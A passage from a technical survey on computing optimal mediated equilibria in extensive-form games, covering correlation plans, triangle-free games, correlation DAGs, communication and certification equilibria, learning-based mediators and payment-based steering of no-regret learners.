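where the sum runs over the actions *a* at *I*, and *s* is the sequence that leads to *I*. In the concert game with a fair coin toss, Player 1 enters while Player 2 is to go to Bach with probability 1/2. That must equal the probability that both go to Bach, which is 1/2, plus the probability that Player 1 goes to Stravinsky while Player 2 goes to Bach, which is 0.

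The number of these constraints is polynomial in the size of the tree. Von Stengel and Forges proved that the constraints are sufficient for two-player games without chance moves, so an algorithm can find the best EFCE in these games in polynomial time. With chance moves, the constraints may allow probabilities that no mediator can produce.

### Triangle-free games

Suppose two couriers each see only whether their own road is clear or blocked, then drive to the north or the south depot. Each road is blocked with probability 1/2, independently of the other. If both roads are blocked, both couriers get 1 if they go to different depots and 0 otherwise. If at least one road is clear, both get 1 if they go to the same depot and 0 otherwise.

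No joint plan succeeds in all four cases. To succeed in the three cases with at least one clear road, both couriers must always go to the same depot, but then they also meet when both roads are blocked, which counts as a failure. A mediator can therefore succeed at most three quarters of the time, for a maximum welfare of 1.5.

The linear program would still find a solution with a welfare of 2, because in each of the four cases it can put probability 1/2 on each of the two successful combinations of depots. Each courier then goes north with probability 1/2 whatever the other sees, so all the sums are correct. The probabilities in each case are possible on their own, but no single distribution over joint plans produces the probabilities in all four cases.

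Farina and Sandholm found a condition that rules out such false solutions. It concerns two information sets of one player that follow the same sequence, and two of the other player that also follow a common sequence, which form four pairs with one information set from each player. A game is *triangle-free* if, for every such choice, at most two of the four pairs have a path through the tree that passes through both information sets. The couriers' game fails this test because all four combinations of clear and blocked roads can occur.

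If both couriers saw both roads, the game would be triangle-free, because each situation of one courier could occur with only one situation of the other. Farina and Sandholm prove that every two-player game with only public chance moves is triangle-free. This includes games whose only randomness comes from dice rolled in view of both players or cards dealt face up. Some games with private chance moves are also triangle-free, for example if only one player sees a coin flip and the other has just one decision to make. A program can check in polynomial time whether a game is triangle-free.

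In triangle-free games, the simple constraints are enough, so the linear program finds the best EFCE, EFCCE or NFCCE in polynomial time. The proof fills in the correlation plan step by step, splitting each probability among the next actions, and shows that the entries never conflict. Every corner of the solution set therefore consists of zeros and ones, so it represents a single joint plan. The false solution for the couriers, by contrast, is a corner that contains halves.

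The linear program can still be too large for a computer's memory, because the number of entries can grow with the square of the tree's size. A version of *Battleship* with 191,916 end points has 3.9 million relevant pairs of sequences. Zhang and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to compute the best EFCE this way on a machine with 64 gigabytes.

*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) gives an algorithm for another tractable class of games. Players move one at a time, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same state, so a graph can describe the game more briefly than a tree. The algorithm approximates the best EFCE to any desired precision, and each extra digit of precision adds only moderately to its running time.

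### The correlation DAG

Zhang and colleagues introduced a method that works for any number of players and any chance moves. It takes the game tree and builds a *correlation DAG*. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, consists of points and arrows that never lead back to where they started. This one describes the whole problem as a series of decisions by the mediator:

1. The algorithm groups the points of the tree into *public states*. All the players always know whether play has reached a given public state.
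2. For each public state, it works out where play could be, given the mediator's earlier recommendations. This includes points that play could reach only if one player had disobeyed.
3. It adds an arrow for each way the mediator could recommend an action at every information set that might need one.
4. It merges decisions that have the same set of possible positions, so that it doesn't have to repeat the rest of the graph for each of them.
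5. It solves a linear program based on the arrows and the obedience constraints.

The size of the graph depends mainly on how much private information the players have. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a number *k*, the largest number of different private situations, counted across all players, in any public state. In three-player Kuhn poker with four cards, each player may hold any of the four, so *k* is 12. If players have at most *b* actions at a time and the tree has depth *d*, the number of arrows is at most a polynomial in the size of the tree times:

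- (*b* + 1)*ᵏ* for NFCCE
- (*b* + *d* − 2)*ᵏ* for EFCCE
- (*bd*)*ᵏ* for EFCE

For NFCCE, the graph only has to record whether each private situation can arise and, if so, which of the *b* actions the mediator recommends there. For EFCCE, it must also allow for a player who stopped obeying at an earlier information set. For EFCE, it must also record which recommendation that player ignored.

Small increases in *k* can make the computation much larger and slower. Adding a fifth card to three-player Kuhn poker raises *k* from 12 to 15. The graph for the best EFCE grows from about 263,000 arrows to 4.1 million, and the computing time rises from less than a second to 80 seconds.

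The size of the tree affects the computing time less than *k* does. Zhang and colleagues also tested the last three tricks of a simplified three-player bridge game. When all the cards were visible, the tree had 379,008 end points and *k* was 3, and computing the best EFCE took 17 seconds. With hidden cards and 50 possible deals, the tree had only 10,300 end points, but *k* was 15 and the computation took almost two minutes.

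#### A lower bound that has lost some of its support

The depth of the tree appears in the exponential part of the bounds for EFCCE and EFCE but not in the bound for NFCCE. Zhang and colleagues give evidence that some difference of this kind is unavoidable. Using a version of the committee game, they prove that no algorithm can optimise over all correlation plans for EFCCE or EFCE in time *f*(*k*) times a polynomial in the size of the game, whatever the function *f*, even with two actions per decision. The result covers every method they know of, but someone might find the best equilibrium without optimising over correlation plans.

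The proof assumes the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], which implies that no algorithm can find a clique of *k* people in time *f*(*k*) times a polynomial in the number of people. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this conjecture follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables.

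The lower bound lost this support in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. FPT ≠ W[1] is weaker than the hypothesis, so it may still be true, but it no longer follows from a widely accepted one. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

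The refutation does not make mediators easier to compute in practice. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

### Column generation

When *k* is large, the correlation DAG may not fit in memory. For two-player games, Zhang and colleagues offer an alternative, *two-sided column generation*, which starts with a few correlation plans and adds others only when they are useful:

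1. The algorithm starts with a simple plan, in which both players choose at random at every information set.
2. A linear program looks for the best equilibrium that it can build from the stored plans. If there is none yet, it minimises the players' gain from disobeying.
3. The solution puts a price on each constraint. The algorithm uses these prices to search for the new plan that promises the largest improvement.
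4. If no plan promises an improvement, the current equilibrium is the best one. Otherwise, the algorithm stores the new plan and returns to step 2.

Each new plan fixes one player's actions and lets the other player randomise. In an earlier, one-sided version of the method, the players could not swap these roles. In the two-sided version, the linear program can keep either player's half of a stored plan and choose a new strategy for the other player. This produces more equilibria from the same stored plans, so the algorithm needs fewer plans.

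The search in step 3 takes the most computation. Some of its variables must be exactly 0 or 1, and such problems can take exponential time to solve. The algorithm may also need to repeat the search many times. However, an operator can stop early, because once step 2 has found an equilibrium, every later solution is also an equilibrium and has at least as much welfare.

### How large a game these methods can solve

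Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on two-player games, with a limit of six hours and 64 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the faster method for the largest versions of *Battleship* and the smuggling game Sheriff that they solved, and for two versions of a ridesharing game. The last column shows the highest welfare possible if players must commit to the mediator's whole plan before play starts.

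| Game | End points | *k* | Method | Time for best EFCE | EFCE welfare | NFCCE welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Battleship*, 3 × 2 grid, four rounds** | 969,516 | 12 | DAG | 57 min | −0.489 | 0 |
| **Sheriff, bribes up to 3, three rounds** | 5,632 | 12 | DAG | 2.5 s | 15.000 | 18.182 |
| **Ridesharing, first map** | 4,356 | 40 | Column generation | 12.5 min | 9.367 | 9.398 |
| **Ridesharing, second map** | 4,096 | 44 | Column generation | 6.6 min | 10.791 | 10.961 |

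The graph for *Battleship* had 49 million arrows, and every other method ran out of memory. In *Sheriff*, column generation had not found the best EFCE after six hours. In both ridesharing games, the correlation DAG ran out of memory, and one-sided column generation took more than six hours. Since *k* is easy to compute, an operator can use it to choose a method before starting.

The ridesharing game is the closest of these to a real mediator's task. Two drivers start at random places on a small road network, and each earns a reward for every request they reach before the other. If they arrive together, neither gets the reward. They can see each other only when they are at the same place or neighbouring places. The game is not triangle-free, so the simpler linear program could give a wrong answer.

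In the ridesharing games, letting drivers reject each instruction after hearing it reduced the highest welfare by less than 2%, compared with making them commit to a whole route in advance. In Sheriff, the same freedom reduced it by about 18%. Both figures compare two kinds of mediator, so they do not measure how much either would improve on having none.

Each driver in these ridesharing games makes at most three moves. A real service has many more drivers and lets them keep driving, so *k* would be much larger than the 44 of the second map. Its operator would have to simplify the game, accept an equilibrium that may not be the best, or use a different kind of mediator. Zhang and Sandholm trace the hardness of finding the best equilibrium to the mediator's imperfect memory, and they recommend a different kind of mediator for many such applications.

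## Mediators that collect reports from agents

Agents often know things that the mediator doesn't, such as their own costs, deadlines or positions. The password scheme for job applicants worked only because the mediator knew which applicants were strong. A mediator that has to ask may get false answers, so its rules must give each agent a reason to report truthfully and to follow its recommendations. In a *communication equilibrium*, each agent does best by doing both if the others do too.

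### Lying first and disobeying afterwards

Suppose two software agents each choose between two servers, East and West. The first agent doesn't mind which it uses. The second pays 2 for using West and nothing for using East. Only the second agent knows whether it needs the first agent's data or runs heavy jobs. If it needs the data, it pays 4 in transfer fees when the two are on different servers. If it runs heavy jobs, it loses 4 through delays when they share a server. The example has the same structure as one about holiday destinations in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015).

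The mediator asks the second agent which kind it is and tosses a coin to choose a server for the first. If the second agent reports heavy jobs, the mediator recommends the server that the first agent is not using. If it reports that it needs the data, the mediator recommends East. An agent that needs the data then has these options:

| Report | Response to the recommendation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
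| **Truth** | Obey | 2 |
| **Truth** | Disobey | 4 |
| **Lie** | Obey | 5 |
| **Lie** | Disobey | 1 |

After a lie, the mediator always names the server where the first agent is not. If the second agent goes to the other server instead, it always ends up next to the data and pays only the fee of 2 for West, which it owes half of the time.

The operator has to check every combination of lies and disobedience. A plan can pass a test of honesty that assumes obedience, and a test of obedience that assumes honesty, and still let an agent gain by lying and then disobeying.

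A better plan uses the report to place the first agent. If the second agent needs the data, the mediator sends both to East. If the second agent runs heavy jobs, the mediator sends the first agent to West and the second to East. The second agent has zero cost in either case, so it has no reason to lie. A mediator that doesn't pass on what the second agent reported can't do as well. If the two kinds of agent are equally likely, the lowest average cost such a mediator can achieve is 1.

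### The revelation principle

A mediator and its agents could exchange messages in many ways, including codes, vague hints and several rounds of questions. By the *revelation principle*, any outcome that some protocol can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by a *direct* protocol, in which agents report what they know, receive a recommended action and have no reason to lie or disobey. The operator therefore needs to consider only direct protocols.

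The proof starts with an equilibrium of any protocol and gives each player an assistant that knows the player's strategy in that equilibrium. Each player reports its private information to its assistant. The assistant exchanges messages with the original mediator as the player would have done, then recommends the action the player would have chosen. If a player could gain by lying to its assistant or ignoring the advice, it could also have gained in the original protocol by behaving as the misled assistant does and changing the final action in the same way. That is impossible because the original strategies were an equilibrium. The assistants and the original mediator together form the direct mediator.

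The principle assumes that agents lose nothing by reporting. Zhang and Sandholm point out that it can fail if agents prefer to keep information to themselves. An agent that already knows everything relevant gets nothing from the mediator in return for a report, so even a slight dislike of disclosure would keep it silent.

### Report, recommend, act

To find the best communication equilibrium, Zhang and Sandholm add the mediator to the game as an extra player. Wherever a player moves in the original tree, the new game has three stages:

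1. **Report:** the player tells the mediator which information set it has reached. It may name a false one or stay silent.
2. **Recommend:** the mediator recommends an action that is available at the information set the player named. A player that has stayed silent gets no advice for the rest of the game.
3. **Act:** the player takes any action it likes.

Two restrictions keep this game small. The first is that a player's next report must be compatible with its earlier reports and the recommendations it received. An incompatible report would expose the player at once, so the mediator can treat it as if the player had sent no report.

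The other restriction is that at most one player may deviate. Once a player has lied or disobeyed, everyone else must be honest and obedient until the end. This leaves out nothing that matters for equilibrium, because an equilibrium only has to rule out gains by one player deviating alone.

Any situation in the new game can therefore be described by the actual point play has reached and what the deviating player has reported. If the original tree has |*H*| points and the players have |Σ| sequences in total, there are at most about |*H*||Σ| such situations. Without the restriction to one deviator, the description would have to include every player's reports. With ten players and 50 sequences each, there could be 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) combinations of reports, compared with 500 possibilities when only one player deviates.

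The best equilibrium is the solution of a linear program. Its main variables describe how likely the mediator is to make each recommendation after each series of reports. The program maximizes expected welfare when everyone is honest and obedient. For each player, a group of constraints calculates the value of the best deviation by working backwards from the end of the game, and requires that this value be no higher than what the player gets by being honest and obedient.

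With *n* players, the program's size is at most proportional to *n*|*H*||Σ|, which is 200,000 for two players, 1,000 points and 100 sequences. An algorithm can therefore find the best communication equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree, for any number of players and any chance moves.

### Why it helps to remember

Finding the best EFCE is NP-hard under the same conditions. Zhang and Sandholm trace the difference to the mediator's memory. If players can't lie to the mediator but may stay silent, and the mediator must forget everything the other players have reported when it advises one of them, the resulting equilibria are exactly the EFCEs. Such a mediator has *imperfect recall*. Linear constraints can compactly describe all the strategies of a mediator that remembers everything, but no such compact description is known for a player with imperfect recall.

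In the example of the two couriers, each saw only one road before choosing a depot. A mediator with the EFCE's limited memory can succeed there at most three quarters of the time, because its advice to one courier can't depend on what the other has seen.

If both couriers report to a mediator with memory, it can use the state of both roads to succeed every time. Neither courier gains by lying, because both already get the highest possible payoff. The plan is also easier to find, because the mediator can choose depots for each of the four cases separately, whereas a mediator without memory must choose advice that fits several cases at once. In the committee game, storing both seat numbers would likewise remove the need to find a clique.

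A ridesharing company has no reason to forget one driver's location when it advises another. Zhang and Sandholm argue that for a mediator like this, equilibria with reports are both a more realistic model and easier to compute.

However, a mediator that relies on reports does not always achieve higher welfare than the best EFCE. It can pass information between players, but it also has to deter lies, which are impossible by definition in an EFCE. In the job application game, both kinds of applicant want the job. A weak applicant can make any report and send any letter that a strong one can, so in a communication equilibrium both must be equally likely to be accepted. The company therefore rejects everyone, as it would without a mediator, and welfare is 6 instead of 10.

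### Reports that agents can prove

The *certification equilibrium*, which Forges and Koessler introduced in 2005, limits the lies a player can tell. At each information set, the player chooses from a list of reports that always includes the truth and silence and may include some falsehoods. If the lists include no falsehoods, Zhang and Sandholm call the result a *full-certification equilibrium*.

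In the job application game, full certification restores a welfare of 10. The mediator tells the company to accept an applicant who has proved to be strong and to reject anyone else. A weak applicant can only admit to being weak or say nothing, and is rejected either way. Compared with the password scheme, the company's expected payoff rises from 6.5 to 8 and the applicant's falls from 3.5 to 2, because weak applicants are no longer accepted by luck.

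Certification also makes the computation much smaller. Because players can't lie, the program doesn't have to track false reports. It only has to record where a player stopped cooperating and which recommendation, if any, the player ignored. The enlarged game then has at most |*H*|*BD* points, where *B* is the largest number of actions at any point and *D* is the depth of the tree. For a tree with 100,000 points, three actions and a depth of ten, the limit is 3 million. If the players had 10,000 sequences and could lie freely, the limit would be a billion.

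Software agents could prove some facts easily. An agent might forward a supplier's digitally signed quote to prove a cost, or a signed bank statement to prove that it can pay. Some hardware can certify which program a computer is running. An agent can still withhold a document, so the mediator has to allow for silence. It can also mislead with genuine documents, such as by forwarding only the higher of two quotes. Reports about preferences usually can't be proved, because no signature shows how much an agent's owner wants something.

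Outside computing, Kearns and colleagues mention organ matching, where a mediator can test blood types, and financial markets, where firms may face legal penalties for misrepresenting facts about themselves.

#### When honest reports are not enough

With partial proof, the revelation principle needs an extra assumption, the *nested range condition*. It requires that if a player in one situation can pretend to be in another, it can also make every report available to a player who is really in that other situation. Proofs of funds satisfy the condition. An agent with 100 dollars can pass for one with 60, and it can also show any smaller amount that an agent with 60 could.

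The condition fails when agents can tell small lies undetected but not large ones. Suppose agents report how busy they are, and a monitor catches any exaggeration of more than ten percentage points. An agent at 50% of capacity can claim 60%, and an agent at 60% can claim 70%, but an agent at 50% cannot claim 70%.

Suppose a mediator wants a shared server to give priority to agents at 60% or more, and every agent wants priority. If the mediator gives priority to agents that report 60%, agents at 50% will claim 60% and get priority too. If it requires a report of 70%, agents at 60% will exaggerate and get priority, but agents at 50% can't claim 70%. The second rule works only because some agents lie, so no rule based on honest reports can replace it.

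When the condition fails, Zhang and Sandholm's linear program still finds the best equilibrium in which all agents report honestly, but an equilibrium in which some agents do not may be better.

### What reports are worth in test games

Zhang and Sandholm compared the different kinds of mediator in small versions of *Battleship*, the smuggling game Sheriff and the ridesharing game. The table shows the highest welfare for each kind, with the computing time in brackets. The EFCE figures come from the earlier work on the correlation DAG and column generation.

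| Game | End points | EFCE | Full certification | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Battleship*, 2 × 2 grid** | 1,072 | −0.525 (0.17 s) | −0.525 (0.06 s) | −0.750 (3.8 s) |
| **Sheriff, three rounds** | 5,632 | 15.000 (2.5 s) | 15.000 (1.8 s) | 0.820 (17 min) |
| **Ridesharing, first map** | 4,356 | 9.367 (12.5 min) | 9.622 (0.16 s) | 9.592 (3.2 min) |
| **Ridesharing, second map** | 4,096 | 10.791 (6.6 min) | 11.485 (0.19 s) | 11.464 (7.7 min) |
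| **Ridesharing, first map, longer** | 229,888 | Out of memory | 10.500 (2.3 s) | Out of memory |

In the ridesharing games, reports raise welfare because the mediator can use one driver's position when it advises the other. On the second map, welfare is about 6% higher than under the best EFCE. If the drivers can't prove their reports, and so could lie, welfare falls by less than half a percent.

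In Sheriff, the possibility of lying lowers welfare from 15 to 0.82. The smuggler wants to hide illegal cargo from the sheriff, so the mediator can't rely on what the smuggler reports. In the smallest versions of Sheriff and Battleship, all communication equilibria give the players the same payoffs, up to rounding. A mediator that collects unprovable reports adds nothing to welfare in these two games, because every Nash equilibrium is also a communication equilibrium in which the mediator does nothing.

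The computing times also show that a polynomial-time method can be impractical. The linear program for communication equilibria can grow with the square of the tree's size, and it was often the slowest of the three to solve. It ran out of memory on a version of *Battleship* with 19,116 end points, while computing the best EFCE for the same game took six seconds.

### Learning the best mediator

For larger games, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, replace the linear program with a contest between two learning algorithms. One plays the mediator. The other plays a *deviator*, which looks for profitable ways to lie or disobey:

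1. Chance decides whether there is a deviator and, if so, which player it controls. The mediator does not learn the result.
2. The game takes place with the mediator's advice. Every player is honest and obedient, except one that the deviator controls.
3. The payoffs are such that the mediator's expected payoff is welfare minus *λ* times the players' total gain from deviating. The deviator gets the opposite.

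The number *λ* sets how heavily the mediator is penalized when agents could gain by disobeying its recommendations. In chicken, a mediator that always tells both drivers to swerve achieves a welfare of 12, but each driver can gain 1 by going, so its score is 12 − 2*λ*. The best correlated equilibrium has no penalty and scores 10.5. If *λ* is 0.5, always recommending "swerve" scores 11, which is more than the equilibrium. Once *λ* is above 0.75, the equilibrium has the highest score. Every game has a critical value of *λ* above which the mediator's best strategy is the best correlated equilibrium.

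This contest is zero-sum, so the operator can use the fast learning methods developed for poker. After *T* rounds, the error of the mediator's average strategy is proportional to *T*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. With a faster variant, the error is proportional to *T*^(−1/2), and halving it takes 4 times as many. With another variant, the mediator's latest strategy is also guaranteed to converge, so the operator doesn't have to average over the earlier ones.

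Zhang and colleagues compared learning with the linear program on 23 games, with a limit of one hour each and a permitted error of 1% of the payoff range. For communication equilibria, the linear program ran out of time on 11 games and learning on six. For full certification, the linear program ran out of time on five games and learning on one. On a ridesharing game with 6,238 points, learning found a communication equilibrium in 4 seconds, while the linear program took almost nine minutes. The learning times are for the best settings they tried and exclude the time needed to find those settings.

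The critical value of *λ* can be large, which widens the range of payoffs and makes the contest unsuitable for neural networks that learn only approximate strategies. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a second version. The operator guesses a level of welfare, and the deviator tries to show either that the mediator falls short of it or that some player can gain by deviating. The operator raises the guess if the deviator fails and lowers it otherwise. About ten contests are enough to find the best welfare to within a thousandth of its range, and the payoffs stay small.

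They used this version with neural networks to design a four-round auction that was too large for exact methods. The auction brought the seller more revenue than any second-price auction. But a neural network that plays the deviator may miss a profitable lie, so its failure to find one does not prove that none exists.

Players can also reach a communication equilibrium by learning, without anyone computing it. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) extends swap regret to *untruthful swap regret*, which also counts what a player could have gained by misreporting its private information. If all players keep this regret low, their play converges to a communication equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

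### Limiting the gain from lying in large games

An operator who solves for the best communication equilibrium has to know the probability distribution of the agents' private information. Another approach, for games with many agents, doesn't need this distribution. The mediator collects reports, computes an equilibrium of the game they describe, and ensures that no single report has much effect on the advice to the other agents.

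This precaution is necessary even if no agent's actions matter much to the others. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which people choose between the beach and the mountains. Everyone prefers company, and a person gets 10 for joining everyone else at their favourite place and 5 for joining them at the other. Suppose the mediator sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half prefer it, and to the mountains otherwise. If 501 of 1,001 people prefer the mountains, everyone goes to the beach. But if one of the 501 claims to prefer the beach, the mediator sends everyone to the mountains, and the liar gets 10 instead of 5.

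The rule in this example is perverse, but sensible goals can create the same problem. Kearns and colleagues note that a small change in the input to the linear program for the best correlated equilibrium can completely change its solution.

Their remedy adapts *differential privacy*, a standard way to limit what a computation reveals about any one person's data. Under *joint differential privacy*, a player's report can change the probability of any combination of recommendations to the other players by at most a factor of e^*ε*, plus a small constant *δ*. With an *ε* of 0.05, the factor is about 1.05. The player's own recommendation can depend on its report to any degree, because good advice must fit the player's needs.

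To achieve this, the mediator simulates players who learn to keep their swap regret low, as in the learning methods for ordinary correlated equilibria. It adds random noise to the simulated payoffs, which hides the effect of any single report. More noise gives a smaller *ε* but a less exact equilibrium. In a large game, each player affects the others so little that a small amount of noise is enough.

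If the mediator can verify reports, a player can only stay out or disobey. Kearns and colleagues prove that the most it can gain by doing so is

*η* + *U*(*ε* + *δ* + *β*),

where *η* is the error of the equilibrium, *U* is the highest possible payoff and *β* is the probability that the computation fails. For a fixed number of actions, and if each player's influence on the others shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, this bound shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/4). Halving it takes about 16 times as many players, so the guarantee suits road traffic better than a negotiation among a dozen agents.

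#### Why privacy alone does not stop lies

The bound does not cover false reports, as the first plan for the two servers shows. In that plan, the mediator chose the first agent's server with a coin toss, so the second agent's report had no effect on the first agent's recommendation. The plan was perfectly private, but the second agent still gained by lying because its own recommendation then revealed the first agent's server.

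Kearns and colleagues (2015) prove that the same bound does cover lies if the mediator computes an approximate Nash equilibrium instead of a correlated one. A player's recommendation then contains no useful information about the others' random choices, so the player gains nothing by lying to get a different recommendation.

One paper gives an efficient method for large congestion games, such as one in which drivers report where they are and where they want to go. The mediator simulates drivers who keep switching to better routes, but shows these simulated drivers only noisy counts of the traffic on each road. The paper left open whether a similar mediator exists for every large game.

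Using a Nash equilibrium means giving up the gains from correlation, such as the increase in welfare from 9.33 to 10.5 in chicken. The operator also cannot choose which equilibrium the method finds. Kearns and colleagues can guarantee good welfare only in certain classes of games, including many models of traffic, in which every equilibrium achieves a substantial fraction of the highest possible welfare. Such a mediator can still help agents who know little about one another, because without it they may do much worse than in any equilibrium of the full-information game.

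## Mediators that pay agents or play for them

Agents may settle on a poor equilibrium and ignore a mediator that only sends messages, because following a recommendation is worthwhile only if the others follow theirs. Such a mediator also can't get an agent to take a dominated action, such as cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. A mediator that can pay agents can move them out of a poor equilibrium, at an average cost that shrinks towards zero. A mediator that plays on the agents' behalf can also sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

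### Paying agents to change equilibrium

Suppose two companies' agents exchange data every day, and each chooses between an old format and a new one. An agent that uses the old format earns 0.5 whatever the other does. An agent that uses the new format earns 1 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise. Both agents using the new format is an equilibrium, and so is both using the old one. If the agents have learned to use the old format and one switches alone, its earnings drop from 0.5 to 0.

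Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study how a mediator can get agents out of such a trap. The agents play the same game for *T* rounds. The mediator knows the game but not how the agents learn, and assumes only that each agent's average regret tends to zero, counting any payments as part of what the agent earns. The mediator may pay agents but not fine them. In the *steering problem*, it must bring play to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round tends to zero. Without a limit on payments, the task would be trivial, because the mediator could pay for any behaviour.

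In the data example, the mediator can pay an agent 0.1 for using the new format if the other agent uses it too, and 1.1 if the other uses the old one. An agent that uses the old format gets no payment. Including payments, an agent then earns:

| | Other uses new format | Other uses old format |
|---|---|---|
| **New format** | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 = 1.1 |
| **Old format** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new format is now better whatever the other agent does, so both agents learn to use it. Once they have, the mediator pays each of them only 0.1 per round and rarely has to pay the 1.1 it promised.

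The same rule works for any pure equilibrium of a one-shot game with payoffs between 0 and 1. An agent that plays its part gets a small bonus *α*, plus 1 if any other agent doesn't play its part. The payment of 1 comes from *K-Implementation* (2004), in which Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that an outside party can make a pure Nash equilibrium weakly dominant by promising payments that cost nothing once everyone plays it. The bonus makes playing the equilibrium strictly better. Without it, a no-regret agent might choose a different action that is equally good.

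A smaller bonus is cheaper but gives agents less reason to change. An agent loses at least *α* in each round it does not play its part, so an agent with an average regret of *r* can do this in at most a fraction *r*/*α* of the rounds. If *r* is 0.01 and *α* is 0.1, that is at most one round in ten. In the data example, the mediator then pays each agent at most 0.1 per round in bonuses and another 0.1 on average in compensation.

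The best bonus is roughly proportional to the square root of the regret. With standard learning algorithms, average regret over *T* rounds shrinks as *T*^(−1/2), so average payments and the share of rounds off target both shrink as *T*^(−1/4). Reducing them to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

### Why a fixed total budget is not enough

The average payment shrinks, but the total keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mediator cannot guarantee success with any fixed total budget.

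The data example shows why. While both agents use the old format, the mediator must offer one of them more than 0.5 to make switching alone worthwhile. Suppose the agents use the old format in every round in which that is an equilibrium, given the payments on offer. In any other round, they choose formats for which the mediator pays them more than 0.5. A mediator with a budget of 10 can pay for fewer than 20 such rounds, after which the agents always use the old format. Only those rounds can add to their regret, so their average regret still tends to zero.

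These agents are designed to be difficult. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every agent with vanishing regret, but ordinary learning algorithms may well move to the better equilibrium before the money runs out.

### Steering in games with several moves

In an extensive-form game, the method depends on what the mediator can observe. With *full feedback*, it sees each agent's complete strategy, including what the agent would have done at information sets that play never reached. This might be possible if the agents submitted their programs to the mediator. Each payment then has three parts:

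- a bonus for following the target strategy
- an adjustment that makes the agent's earnings what they would have been if all the others had followed the target
- a top-up that prevents the total from being negative, which does not depend on the agent's own strategy and so does not affect its choices

Average payments again shrink in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), and no single payment has to exceed 3 if the game's payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

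With *trajectory feedback*, the mediator sees only the moves that agents actually make. If every agent follows the target, the mediator pays each a small bonus. If any agent deviates, the mediator pays a larger amount *P* to each agent that followed the target and nothing to those that deviated.

No fixed limit on *P* is high enough for every game. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game about hunting. In the three-player version, chance picks one of four situations with equal probability. In three of them, a single player, different in each, chooses between hunting a hare, which earns that player 0.5, and hunting a stag, which earns nothing. In the fourth, the players choose in turn, starting with a random one. If any player chooses the hare, the game ends and no one earns anything, but if all three choose the stag, each earns 1. Players don't know which situation they are in when they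 choose.

Each player's expected payoff is 1/4 if everyone always chooses the stag and 1/8 if everyone always chooses the hare. Both are equilibria, so the mediator has to reward players for switching from hare to stag. It could pay players who choose the stag when hunting alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched, because players would still hunt alone just as often.

The alternative is to pay a player who opens the fourth situation with "stag" and is followed by someone who chooses "hare". Once everyone has switched, this no longer happens and the payments stop. But while the others still choose "hare", a player who switches can earn this payment in only one round out of 12. Switching lowers the player's payoff by an average of 1/8 per round, so the payment must be more than 1.5. With *n* players it must be more than *n*/2, which means more than 50 for a hundred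 players.

The mediator can still succeed if *P* grows slowly, in proportion to *T*^(1/8). The average payment then shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds, rather than the 16 times as many needed under full feedback.

### Combining payments with recommendations

Payments alone cannot always steer agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise. If the mediator also makes recommendations, it can make "obey every recommendation" the target strategy and pay agents for following it. It can then steer them to any extensive-form correlated equilibrium or communication equilibrium.

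In the best correlated equilibrium of chicken, a driver told to swerve is indifferent between swerving and going. A small bonus makes obeying strictly better, and the promised compensation means a driver no longer has to trust the other to obey. The drivers' welfare, excluding payments, can then approach 10.5 while the average payment tends to zero.

A mediator that doesn't know the best equilibrium in advance can learn it while steering, using the penalty *λ* from the contest between a mediator and a deviator. Average payments then shrink in proportion to *T*^(−1/6). For games with several moves, this method needs full feedback, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether trajectory feedback could be enough.

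The researchers tested the trajectory-feedback method on small versions of *Battleship*, Sheriff, the ridesharing game and three-player Kuhn poker, with agents that used CFR+, a learning algorithm developed for poker. For each game, they computed the best equilibrium of each of several kinds, let the agents play ten rounds without payments, and then began steering. The agents reached the target payoffs in every game. In most cases, a fixed *P* of 8 or less brought them to the exact equilibrium after a finite number of rounds, so the growing payments in the theory seem to be a precaution against unusual games and learners. Larger payments worked faster but cost more.

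Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so total welfare is fixed, and the researchers steered play towards the equilibrium that was best for the first player. A mediator can use the same payments to favour whichever player its operator chooses.

The guarantee also assumes that each agent learns for itself. If *P* is large, two agents that share their earnings could take turns disobeying so that the other collects the compensation.

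### Binding promises between agents

Steering is cheap only if the target is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma used above, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so to sustain mutual cooperation the mediator would have to pay each player at least 2 in every round, forever.

The players could pay each other instead, if something enforces their promises. If each promises to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating, cooperation becomes the dominant action. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 3, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 − 2.1 = 2.9. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2.1 and defecting earns 1.

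However, players may use such promises to hurt each other. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate an earlier result by Jackson and Wilkie with an uneven game of chicken:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **First driver goes** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

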